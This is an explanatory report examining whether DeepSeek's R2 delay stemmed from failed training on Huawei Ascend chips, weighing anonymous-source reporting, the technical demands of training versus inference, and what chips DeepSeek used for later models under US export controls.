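# DeepSeek R2's delay and failed training on Huawei Ascend chips as evidence on US export controls

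## What was reported about DeepSeek R2 and Huawei's chips, and how well is it supported?

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, run by its founder Liang Wenfeng and backed by his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before it answers), as a free download. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that by 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips most AI developers rely on, lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day.

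In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the expected successor to R1, on chips from the Chinese technology group Huawei, had failed, and had gone back to Nvidia chips. The story mattered beyond DeepSeek because the United States restricts which Nvidia chips Chinese companies may buy, and people disagree about whether the restrictions hold China back or push it to build its own chips. Almost everything known about the episode comes from anonymous sources.

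### The chips and the controls

Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It runs on many chips working in sync. The first and largest part of training is called pre-training, and the later refinement is called post-training. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, which usually takes less computing power. Nvidia's chips are used for both training and inference. Huawei sells a rival family called Ascend, whose 910B and 910C versions were current in 2025. Programs use Nvidia's chips through a software layer called CUDA and Huawei's through one called CANN, so a company that has built its training system around one has to rewrite a good deal of code before it can use the other.

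US export controls require a licence for, or bar, sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. The dates that bear on R2 are these:

- **October 2022:** Washington introduces the first broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines, and tightens them in later years. Nvidia responds with weakened chips for China, of which the H20 is the one that matters here.
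- **April 2025:** The Trump administration prohibits exports of the H20 as well, with immediate effect, as SiliconANGLE recounts in *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025).
- **July 2025:** Washington reverses itself and lets Nvidia resume H20 sales, according to Investing.com's *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025).
- **Mid-August 2025:** Nvidia and its competitor AMD get their licences, on condition that they hand 15% of the revenue to the US government, as Goldman (2025) reports in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*. In the same week China's internet regulator summons Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and some smaller firms and asks them to justify their H20 purchases. That detail comes from Reuters' sources, relayed in TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip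 Hurdles* (2025).

The R2 story cited anonymous sources and appeared in the same week that Beijing was pressing companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. People at DeepSeek who wanted permission to keep using Nvidia's chips would have had a reason to emphasize Ascend's faults. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers have no way to check.

### The Financial Times report

The article, the Financial Times' *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* (2025), appeared on 14 August. The most direct quotation from it is in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025): DeepSeek "encountered persistent technical issues during its R2 training process using Ascend chips". For who told the newspaper what, the best guides are Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model on Huawei* and Fudzilla's *DeepSeek's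 R2 model delayed* (2025). Taken claim by claim, the report looks like this:

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| After R1's release, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend instead of Nvidia | Three unnamed people (insideHPC, Tom's Hardware) |
| Training R2 on Ascend ran into persistent technical problems, so DeepSeek used Nvidia for training and Ascend for inference | The same three people (insideHPC) |
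| Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek, and even so there was no successful training run on Ascend | Unnamed sources, number not given (insideHPC, TrendForce) |
| DeepSeek was still working with Huawei to make R2 run on Ascend for inference | Unnamed sources, number not given (TrendForce) |
| The training trouble was the main reason the launch slipped from May | One unnamed person (Tom's Hardware, Fudzilla) |
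| Slow data labelling also delayed the launch | Another unnamed person (Fudzilla) |

Commentators rely on the claim in the fifth row, which has the least support. Three people told the newspaper that DeepSeek tried Ascend and had trouble, but only one said the trouble was the main reason R2 was late. Investing.com gives the "main reason" claim without saying that it came from a single person, so someone who first saw the story there would think the claim was as well supported as the rest.

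The dozens of outlets that ran the story within a day or two were retelling the Financial Times, so they should not be counted as separate reports. The Reuters item, Mishra (2025), *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues*, is one sentence long and attributes everything to the newspaper. SiliconANGLE nevertheless credited the three anonymous sources to Reuters, which makes one investigation look like two. Some retellings also added detail. Tom's Hardware wrote of "persistent Huawei hardware failures" where the quoted original has only "technical issues", which could equally mean software problems. TweakTown's *Huawei pressure blamed for DeepSeek's next-gen AI model delay* identifies the Ascend 910C as the chip that caused the trouble and the H20 as its replacement, but neither detail appears in the fuller accounts.

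Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is the only person quoted by name. He told the newspaper that Huawei was having "growing pains" and that leading models trained on its chips were "a matter of time". He gave an outsider's opinion of Huawei's prospects and did not claim to know what happened at DeepSeek.

### Other explanations for the delay

R2 was already late seven weeks earlier, and the reported reasons were different. On 26 June the technology news site The Information reported, citing two people who knew about the matter, that DeepSeek had not set a release date because Liang was not satisfied with the model's performance. It also reported a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips in China after the April ban.

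News outlets summarised The Information's report differently on what the chip shortage affected. Reuters, in *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips* (2025), said it could hamper R2's adoption after release, because customers would lack the chips for inference. SiliconANGLE, in *DeepSeek's newest model delayed by GPU export restrictions* (2025), said that DeepSeek itself lacked the chips to improve R2. The Decoder, in *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage*, likewise said that the controls disrupted development. TechNode combined the two accounts, attributing the delay to the H20 restrictions and adding that the shortage was also affecting customers who ran the older R1. The claim that The Information showed export controls delayed R2 relies on the reading that the shortage held back development, which Reuters' more careful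 wording does not support.

None of these June summaries mentions an attempt to train on Ascend. That does not contradict the August story, since a company short of Nvidia chips has more reason to try Huawei's, and a failed training run could leave it with a model its founder dislikes. But if Liang was unhappy with how R2 performed, some version of it must have existed and been tested. According to the August report, DeepSeek never completed a successful run on Ascend, so that version presumably came from Nvidia chips or a partial run. Either way, the Ascend failure was probably not the only thing delaying the release. Fudzilla's account of the Financial Times report also suggests this, since it describes Liang as still dissatisfied with R2's progress in August and wanting more time for a stronger model.

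Data labelling is the work of having people write, check or grade the examples a model learns from. KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) is one of the few short accounts that kept it as a cause of the delay. A document that circulated online in July 2026 gives this explanation some support. It purported to be a transcript of Liang's meeting with investors that May. In the translation that the consultancy Momentum Works published as The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang tells investors that half of the company's core researchers are labelling data and that the bottleneck is time. He has not confirmed the transcript. He also says that Chinese firms had been doing this work for only about half a year, which would put the main effort at the end of 2025, months after R2 missed its date. The transcript makes it plausible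 that labelling slows DeepSeek down, but it doesn't show that it did so in the spring of 2025.

In another account, relayed by TrendForce, the Chinese outlet Mydrivers reported that the data available in China for R2 was poor and that a severe shortage of high-end chips had cut DeepSeek's training efficiency. Mydrivers cited unnamed people in the industry, who were further from the company than the sources used by the Financial Times and The Information, so its account deserves less weight.

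### Two later accounts

For some months the August report was the only one of its kind. In early 2026 the Wall Street Journal, also citing insiders, reported that DeepSeek had tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers in 2025 while developing its new flagship model. The results were not good enough, so DeepSeek turned to Nvidia chips for some of the training, according to The Decoder's summary, *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*. The summary does not call the model R2, but it describes the same sequence of events. It also mentions other Chinese manufacturers, which the August report did not, and this new detail suggests that the Journal did its own reporting.

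The second account came in April 2026 from 36Kr, a Beijing technology news outlet, when DeepSeek released V4, its next flagship model. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated the passage in *DeepSeek V4*. 36Kr reported that V4 was late because DeepSeek had moved its training framework from Nvidia to Ascend and changed how it made decisions. It also reported that in mid-2025 DeepSeek had run into "a relatively serious case of training failure". An insider told the reporter that DeepSeek was then "facing the problem of re-adapting to chips", that people at the company disagreed about the direction of training, and that Liang had made demands that were hard to reconcile in practice.

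Is this independent confirmation? In part. 36Kr had its own insider, and the internal disagreement is not in any account of the Financial Times report, so the passage is more than a translation of old news. It also places a failed run and a move between chips at about the right time. But there are several reasons to hold back:

- 36Kr was writing eight months after the Financial Times and knew the foreign coverage. index.vn's *After 15 months of silence*, published before V4 came out, cites 36Kr as having already passed on a report, credited to Reuters, that the authorities had "encouraged" DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips.
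- The sources are unnamed in both cases, and DeepSeek is a small company. The same people may have spoken to more than one outlet.
- The translated passage never quite states that the run failed on Ascend or because of Ascend. It puts the failure next to the migration and lets the reader connect them. ChinaTalk does connect them, but marks the step as its own inference: DeepSeek's role as a test case for Chinese chips "probably led to a failed training run".
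- The subject is V4. Whether V4 grew out of the project that outsiders called R2 is a reasonable guess that 36Kr does not confirm.

The dates do not fit perfectly either. A failure in "mid-2025", taken literally, comes too late to explain why R2 missed a launch in May, though it could explain why R2 was still unreleased in August.

Together, the three accounts make it likely that DeepSeek seriously tried to train a major model on Ascend chips in 2025 and did not get a usable result. They support much less strongly the claim that this was the main cause of R2's delay. For that claim, no second source clearly confirms the Financial Times's single source. Liang has apparently not settled the matter. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, on the leaked record of the same investor meeting, describes him as cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei's chips but giving few specifics, and it mentions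 no failed run.

### When the official pressure began

Most accounts of the Financial Times report, including those in insideHPC, TrendForce, Tom's Hardware and The Decoder (*Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*), say the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips after R1's release in January 2025. SiliconANGLE says they told DeepSeek to do so following the H20 ban in April. Investing.com says only that the encouragement came earlier, especially as chip exports became contentious during the year.

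The cause of the delay depends on when Chinese officials pressed DeepSeek to use Ascend chips. If they did so in February, DeepSeek could still lawfully buy H20s, and the failed run resulted from Beijing's industrial policy, for which the older US controls were a background reason. If they did so a few months later, after the ban, Washington had just cut off the H20 supply and Ascend was the obvious substitute, so the delay looks much more like a direct effect of the controls.

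SiliconANGLE is the less reliable source here, because it is the only one of these outlets to report that the switch began after the April ban, and it also misattributed the sources. A switch that late would have left less than two months before the planned May launch, and it is hard to see why a company would move a flagship model to unfamiliar chips then and keep the date. Still, "after the release of R1" only sets an earliest date for the pressure, which could have come in February or in May, and nothing in these accounts narrows it down. The earlier date is more likely but not established.

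There is better support for the claim that the Chinese government applied some pressure. In a separate article, Qianer Liu and Juro Osawa of The Information reported that it had been pressing local technology companies to use more locally made chips. How hard it pressed DeepSeek is unclear. Most accounts say the company was "encouraged" to use them, others use the stronger "urged", and nobody reports an order or a penalty.

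### What nobody has reported

Although the episode is often cited, no account with identifiable sourcing gives the Ascend model, the number of chips, or the dates and number of training attempts. The 910C is a fair guess because it was Huawei's best chip at the time, but TweakTown mentions it without citing a source.

It is also not known what type of training run failed. Tom's Hardware noted in August 2025 that it was unclear whether R2 had been fully pre-trained at all. DeepSeek had made R1 by further training an existing model, V3, so "training R2" could mean either pre-training a new model from scratch or post-training an old one. A failure in post-training would be worse news for Huawei, because pre-training is the hardest test of a chip cluster.

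No one has described what went wrong in the training run. The Financial Times' sources complained of unstable chips, slow connections between them and software inferior to Nvidia's, but The Decoder attributes these complaints to industry sources speaking about Chinese chips in general. These problems could plausibly have caused the failure, but no report quotes an engineer diagnosing this particular run. "No successful training run" could mean that the system kept crashing, that it ran but produced a bad model, or that it worked too slowly to be worth finishing.

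## Why is it harder to train a model on Ascend chips than to run one?

The Financial Times reported complaints about unstable chips, slow links and weaker software, all of which matter more in training than in inference. The fault in DeepSeek's run is not public, so the technical evidence can only show what could have failed.

### What a training run demands

Even a very large model can run on only a few machines. DeepSeek's 2026 flagship has 1.6 trillion parameters, but a compressed version can run on two servers with eight 128-gigabyte devices each, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a setup guide for the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. A company with more customers adds more of these two-server groups. The groups work independently, so if one crashes, the others keep running while an operator restarts it.

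Training ties all the chips together, because they are all working on one set of parameters. A single step goes like this:

1. The chips take a batch of text and predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, much as in inference. This is the forward pass.
2. They then work backwards through the model to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. These values are called gradients. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and needs its own kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip.
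3. The chips combine their gradients over the network, so that every copy of a parameter gets the same correction.
4. An optimizer adjusts the parameters, and the next step begins.

Slow links hold back training because the whole cluster has to wait for the slowest exchange of data between chips. Weak software hurts most in the backward pass, since engineers who adapt a model for inference never need its kernels. Training also takes more memory. AdamW, a standard optimizer, typically keeps three 32-bit numbers for every parameter. For V4-Pro that comes to about 19 terabytes, more than nine times the memory of the 16 devices that can run it.

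Instability matters because a pre-training run repeats these steps for weeks. If each chip averaged three years between faults, a cluster of 4,000 would still have a fault about every six and a half hours. Each fault can stop the run until engineers work around the bad chip and reload the last saved copy of the parameters. The cluster then has to redo all the work since that copy was saved. Nvidia clusters have this problem too, but less reliable chips make it worse.

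A rounding error or a bad kernel can make a value slightly wrong without stopping the run. In inference that spoils an answer, but in training the wrong value goes into the parameters and later steps build on it.

Inference on Ascend is not easy either. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of V4-Flash, the smaller counterpart to V4-Pro, on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices. Getting them to work took twelve patches to the plugin that connects vLLM to Huawei's software. Under sustained load, low-level device faults sometimes killed the process, so Yu used a watchdog program to restart the service. Restarting is tolerable on one machine but wastes a lot of computing time when thousands of chips have to stop together.

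Yu also found a bug that appeared when the model was split into consecutive stages on different devices. The software merged data streams that should have stayed separate, which corrupted the output without any warning. Nobody had run that code before because the plugin's standard setup for text models used only one stage. Large training runs depend heavily on this kind of splitting.

### The Shenzhen post-training run

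In July 2026, Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published *SLAI T-Rex*, a detailed account of post-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix384 SuperPOD. They updated every parameter to make the model better at operations research, which covers problems such as scheduling and transport. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 70.16% to 77.33%, so the chips were evidently computing useful gradients.

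This is almost certainly the project that Shenzhen's city government had announced on 5 June. Citing the government's post, Feng reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (2026) that Huawei, the Loop Area Institute and two other Shenzhen institutions had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 of the chips, a figure that does not come from the paper. A Chinese trade-press report, 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026), gave further details that match the paper: operations research data covering four kinds of task in three formats, and a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 34.9%, against 34.22% in the paper. MFU is the share of a cluster's theoretical computing speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic.

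Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* called the announcement dubious, partly because it had no benchmarks or measure of efficiency. The criticism about efficiency was too harsh, since 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026), relaying the city's release on the same day, gave an MFU above 30%. The paper has since supplied benchmarks, but there is still no comparison with the same job on Nvidia chips, which Tom's Hardware also wanted. The team measured its speed-up against an untuned Ascend system.

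When the team profiled that untuned system, communication took up 52.2% of the time the chips spent running kernels. This looks like proof that Huawei's links are slow, but the breakdown suggests otherwise:

| What the chips were exchanging | Share of communication time |
|---|---|
| Partial results within a layer, and gradients and parameters between copies of the model | 48.4% |
| Results passed from one stage of the model to the next | 36.7% |
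| Tokens sent to the model's "experts" and back | 14.5% |

V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, so only 49 billion of its parameters are active at a time, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. This routing can put a heavy load on a network, but here it added little overhead, which the team credited to the SuperPOD's fast links. Much of the time spent passing results between stages was waiting, because some stages had more work than others. Limited memory explains part of the largest item. Each processor had only 64 gigabytes, so the team at first had to split every layer into about four pieces, which required more exchanges. They later split attention layers into only two.

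In this system, the bigger problems were memory and the division of work, though this may not have been true of DeepSeek's cluster in 2025.

The team also decided against using DualPipeV, a variant of the schedule DeepSeek designed for training V3 on Nvidia chips. DualPipeV keeps two pieces of the model on each processor, and the Ascend processors didn't have enough memory for that. DeepSeek may well have run into the same problem when it tried to move its own training system to Ascend.

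The kernels give clearer support to the complaint about software. V4 uses sparse attention, which relates each token to a selection of earlier ones instead of all of them. This reduces the arithmetic but makes the chip access scattered locations in memory. The backward kernel for sparse attention took 16.86% of computing time, more than any other operation, but kept the chip's arithmetic units busy less than a tenth of that time. The main matrix-multiplication kernels, which engineers have tuned for years, kept the chip's matrix unit about 85–95% busy, which suggests that the hardware is fast when the code is written well.

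Writing that code is slow, and many more people write it for Nvidia's CUDA. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent, AuraKernel, that rewrites a kernel, tests it on a real chip and keeps the new version only if it is correct and faster. The agent sped up the sparse-attention backward kernel by up to 1.24 times. The team also merged long chains of tiny operations into single kernels, which made one part of the model run 8.86 times faster. Together with better scheduling and memory use, these changes raised MFU from 11.67% to 34.22%.

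A team that used the public recipe in 2026 got less than 12% of the chips' theoretical speed before tuning. This lower figure is more relevant to R2 because DeepSeek tried about a year earlier, when Huawei's software was less mature.

There is less evidence on stability. The paper's section on long-run training covers only V4-Flash, which trained for 800 steps on 128 processors with no skipped steps and no invalid values. The 128 processors were probably 64 complete chips, since a 910C contains two dies and the paper seems to count each die separately. For V4-Pro, 快科技 reported more than 1,500 steps without such errors, at 27 seconds each. That is about 11 hours of computing, although 快科技 also reported several days of continuous training. Neither run tested how the system would recover from repeated chip failures over a month.

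### From post-training to pre-training

Tom's Hardware noted that finishing a post-training run does not show that Ascend can pre-train a leading model from scratch. The 800-step run on V4-Flash processed at most 0.84 billion tokens (128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step). Pre-training V4-Pro took more than 32 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many.

Post-training also starts from a model that already works, and the Shenzhen team changed it in very small steps. Pre-training starts from random parameters and takes larger steps, so it is more likely to become unstable. One stage of the Shenzhen work was called "continued pre-training", but it too began with DeepSeek's finished model.

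Huawei's own Pangu models provide better evidence on pre-training. *Pangu Ultra* (Yin et al., 2025) reports training a 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend processors at a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) above 50%. The model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, which makes high efficiency easier to reach. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Tang et al., 2025) reports an MFU of 30.0% for a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 processors.

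Both papers appeared before the Financial Times story. If Huawei's account of its own product is accurate, they rule out the simplest reading of that story, that Ascend chips cannot pre-train a large model. Training Pangu Ultra took roughly three times as much computation as training DeepSeek's V3. But Huawei had an advantage that DeepSeek lacked, because it could design its model around the chip. Tang and colleagues used simulations to choose model dimensions that would run well on Ascend. DeepSeek had built its training system for Nvidia chips, and moving such a system to Ascend is a different job from designing one for Ascend, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

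### What low efficiency does to a schedule

A run can also fail by being too slow. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Now imagine doing this on 4,000 Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the peak speed of a 910C at about 7.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in its 2025 analysis of the CloudMatrix 384. Dividing the total by the cluster's peak speed times its MFU gives the length of the run:

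| Size of run | Operations | Days at 11.67% MFU | Days at 34.22% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 104 | 36 |
| V4-Pro | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 299 | 102 |

The number of chips in this example is invented, the calculation allows no time for breakdowns, and an MFU from post-training may not hold in pre-training. But the example shows how a company could abandon a run in which every chip worked. If DeepSeek had planned for five weeks and found that the job would take three and a half months, going back to Nvidia would have been the sensible choice.

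The same arithmetic shows that an often-quoted figure, that a 910C gives about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, is a poor guide to training. Tom's Hardware attributes the figure to earlier tests by DeepSeek, which measured inference and not backward kernels or the exchange of gradients across thousands of chips. Suppose an H100 cluster trains at 40% MFU, with a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. A 910C would do 23% as much useful work as an H100 at the Shenzhen team's starting efficiency, and 67% after the team's tuning on the same hardware.

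## What has DeepSeek trained its models on since?

As of early December 2026, DeepSeek had not released a model called R2. On 21 August 2025, a week after the Financial Times story, it released V3.1, which can answer with or without reasoning first. Its later flagship models work the same way, so it had little need for a separate R line.

There is also no good evidence that DeepSeek has pre-trained a major model on Ascend. Most of what has come out since August 2025 suggests that it kept training on Nvidia chips, possibly including smuggled ones, while Huawei's chips handled more of the inference.

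### V3.1 and the smaller models

V3.1 is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek had solved its training problems, because the company did not pre-train it from scratch. According to the model card, DeepSeek further trained the base version of V3 on about 840 billion tokens so that it could handle longer texts. DeepSeek had pre-trained V3 on Nvidia chips in 2024.

V3.1 drew attention for a number format called UE8M0. Chips calculate faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, but 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, so the software gives each block of numbers a shared scale factor. In UE8M0 the scale factor has eight exponent bits, no sign and no fraction, so it is always a power of two and takes little computation to apply. DeepSeek wrote on its WeChat account that the format was for the next generation of Chinese chips, due out soon. DeepSeek can't have meant the 910C, which has no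 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also handle these scale factors in hardware, so the format isn't evidence of which chips DeepSeek was using.

At about the same time, The Information reported, citing three people with knowledge of the effort, that DeepSeek had decided to train some smaller models on Huawei's chips and keep using Nvidia's for its largest ones. This is consistent with a failed flagship run, since training a smaller model requires fewer chips to work in sync. But the sources described only a decision, and nobody has since named a model that resulted from it.

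### The Blackwell reports

In December 2025 The Information reported, citing six people, that DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, which the US bars from China. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, the chips first went legally to Southeast Asian data centres, and staff from Nvidia or a partner company set them up and checked that they worked. After that, dealers allegedly dismantled the servers, got the parts past customs by misdeclaring them and put the machines back together in China. They reportedly preferred servers with eight chips, which are easier to move than larger systems.

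Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers" but followed up any report of smuggling. This is weaker than a denial. According to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the dealers dismantled the equipment only after it had passed inspection, so the inspectors would have seen a real data centre.

An unnamed senior Trump administration official made a similar claim on 23 February 2026, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, though Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) calls the claim confirmation by the US government. The government may have its own intelligence or may have heard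 from the same people as The Information. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

The official also predicted that the model could come out as early as the following week, but it took two months. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips, yet the company's technical report on the model contains many of them.

### What trained V4?

DeepSeek released the model, V4, as a preview on 24 April 2026. It was the company's first newly pre-trained flagship since V3, so its choice of chips for V4 reveals more than its choice for V3.1.

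Accounts conflict on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Gordon (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors for training. ChinaTalk wrote in one passage that V4 "probably still relied on Nvidia GPUs" and in another, without the "probably", that it was trained on Nvidia chips. Neither cites a document for the claim.

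The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives no support to Gordon's version. Its main text never names the chips used for training, but several details point to Nvidia:

- The DeepSeek team explains how it made the backward pass, which only training uses, produce identical results every time. It describes the work in terms of "SMs", the streaming multiprocessors into which Nvidia divides its chips.
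- The team checked its kernels against hand-written CUDA versions.
- For post-training it describes a "GPU cluster". Where it means Ascend chips, it calls them NPUs, as Huawei does.

DeepSeek's reported validation of V4 on both Nvidia and Ascend chips covered only one component, a scheme that sends tokens to the model's experts while the chips are still calculating, to reduce waiting. It ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version in general inference, and up to 1.96 times as fast in tasks such as generating the practice answers that are graded during reinforcement learning, a part of post-training. DeepSeek published only the CUDA version at the time.

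DeepSeek therefore probably trained V4 mostly on Nvidia chips. It may have used Ascend chips for part of the training, such as generating those practice answers. That could explain 36Kr's report that DeepSeek had moved its training framework to Ascend. Alternatively, DeepSeek may not have finished the move in time for V4.

It is harder to tell which Nvidia chips they were. ChinaTalk described DeepSeek as stuck on Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, which contradicts the US official. V4 stores many of its parameters as 4-bit numbers, and Blackwell can calculate in 4 bits while Hopper cannot. But in post-training DeepSeek converted these parameters back to 8 bits before calculating with them, so Hopper chips could have done the post-training too.

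According to the report, DeepSeek's engineers also had trouble training V4, because the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, kept jumping upwards. Going back to a saved copy of the model helped only for a while. They traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing of tokens seemed to make worse. To address this, they chose the experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters and capped the extreme values. The team blamed the model's design, not the chips. If the failed run of mid-2025 used a similar design, the same problem could have contributed to its failure, and it would have been harder to diagnose on unfamiliar hardware.

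### V4's performance and the shortage of chips

DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the leading models by about three to six months, based on reasoning benchmarks where its results were mixed. V4-Pro was rated 3206 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, against 3168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On Apex, a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored 38.3%, against 54.1% for GPT-5.4 and 60.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. ChinaTalk's writers thought the real gap was wider. The estimate is for April 2026, and whatever the gap's true size, it reflects data, staff and money as well as chips.

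DeepSeek was more direct about chips for inference. In a note to the V4 announcement, quoted by ChinaTalk, it said a shortage of high-end computing power limited how many V4-Pro requests it could serve. It expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume in the second half of the year. This is the company's clearest statement that it lacks chips, but it does not concern training.

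### What DeepSeek and Huawei have built

Huawei and DeepSeek have worked together on inference since early 2025. Over the Lunar New Year holiday that year, they took only a few days to set up and test more than 3,000 Ascend chips to run V3 and R1 in Huawei's cloud. This account comes from a book on Ascend's history, cited in Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), a repost of a report by the financial news service Cailianshe.

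On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of the basic software it had already published for Nvidia chips. They include libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts, and support for TileLang, a language in which engineers can write a kernel once and compile it for different chips. Huawei opened up its low-level instructions to make this possible. Much of this code is useful for training as well as inference, and it addresses the shortage of well-tuned kernels that made Ascend slow in the Shenzhen work described in *SLAI T-Rex*.

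In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, published by SemiAnalysis, Shan and Patel (2026) describe the partnership as a trade in which Huawei gets the leading AI developer it lacks to prove the worth of its chips, and DeepSeek, which already has models and engineers, gets computing power it needs but cannot otherwise buy. Shan and Patel predict that DeepSeek will mainly use Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027.

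Their tests give some grounds for this. The Ascend 950PR they examined has 128 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as each processor in the Shenzhen run. But they measured a single chip and studied how the newer V4.1-Flash runs, not how it trains. The prediction could also come true if DeepSeek serves most of its users on Ascend chips but still trains on Nvidia's.

DeepSeek's newest release, DeepInfer, also concerns inference. Published on 1 December 2026, it is the program DeepSeek uses to serve its models. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that DeepInfer already handles large-scale traffic for V4.1-Flash on Ascend 950 chips. Chu writes for the state-run Global Times and quotes a commentator who calls this an example of "training Chinese models on Chinese chips", although DeepInfer only runs models that have already been trained.

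Chu also mentions that DeepInfer supports "SM100" chips, which are Nvidia's data-centre Blackwells. DeepSeek's engineers could hardly have tuned the program for Blackwell without access to some of these chips, which makes the smuggling reports a little more plausible. That access doesn't confirm the reports, because the engineers could have rented the chips outside China, and tuning a program takes far fewer chips than training a flagship model.

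### The plans to train on Ascend

In September 2026 Liang told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. He probably meant the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei's public roadmap had scheduled for that quarter and described as a chip for training and for generating text.

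Some of the 950DTs have evidently arrived, because the operating figures DeepSeek published with DeepInfer come from machines that use them. Those machines were serving users, and there is no report that DeepSeek has begun a large training run on the chip.

Bloomberg reported in the same month that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. According to TechNode's summary, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), the chips were for inference and DeepSeek had no current plans to train on them. Liang may have had a separate batch in mind for training, or the plan may have changed. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Shan and Patel note that only a fraction of its processor dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei also sells the 950 in several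 weaker grades.

DeepSeek is helping Huawei design later chips, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, describes the same collaboration as closer than a normal supplier-customer relationship, but appears to be relaying that report.

DeepSeek published some advice to chipmakers in general in its V4 report, including how fast the links between chips need to be. For each token sent to an expert, V4-Pro does 6*hd* operations and moves 3*h* bytes, where *h* is the length of the token's internal representation and *d* = 3,072 is the width of the expert. That is 2*d*, or 6,144, operations per byte. Communication can fully overlap with calculation, adding no time, if the chip does no more than 6,144 operations in the time its links take to move one byte.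 At the 910C's peak speed of 7.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that requires about 127 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek advises chipmakers to aim for this balance between calculation speed and link speed, since faster links bring little benefit.

DeepSeek's most ambitious reported plan is to pre-train V5, its next flagship, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Cailianshe reported the plan on 3 November 2026, citing several people in the supply chain, and said Ascend had until then mainly handled inference for DeepSeek's models. This is further evidence against the claim that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) credits the story to STAR Market Daily, a Cailianshe publication, so both articles rest on the same report.

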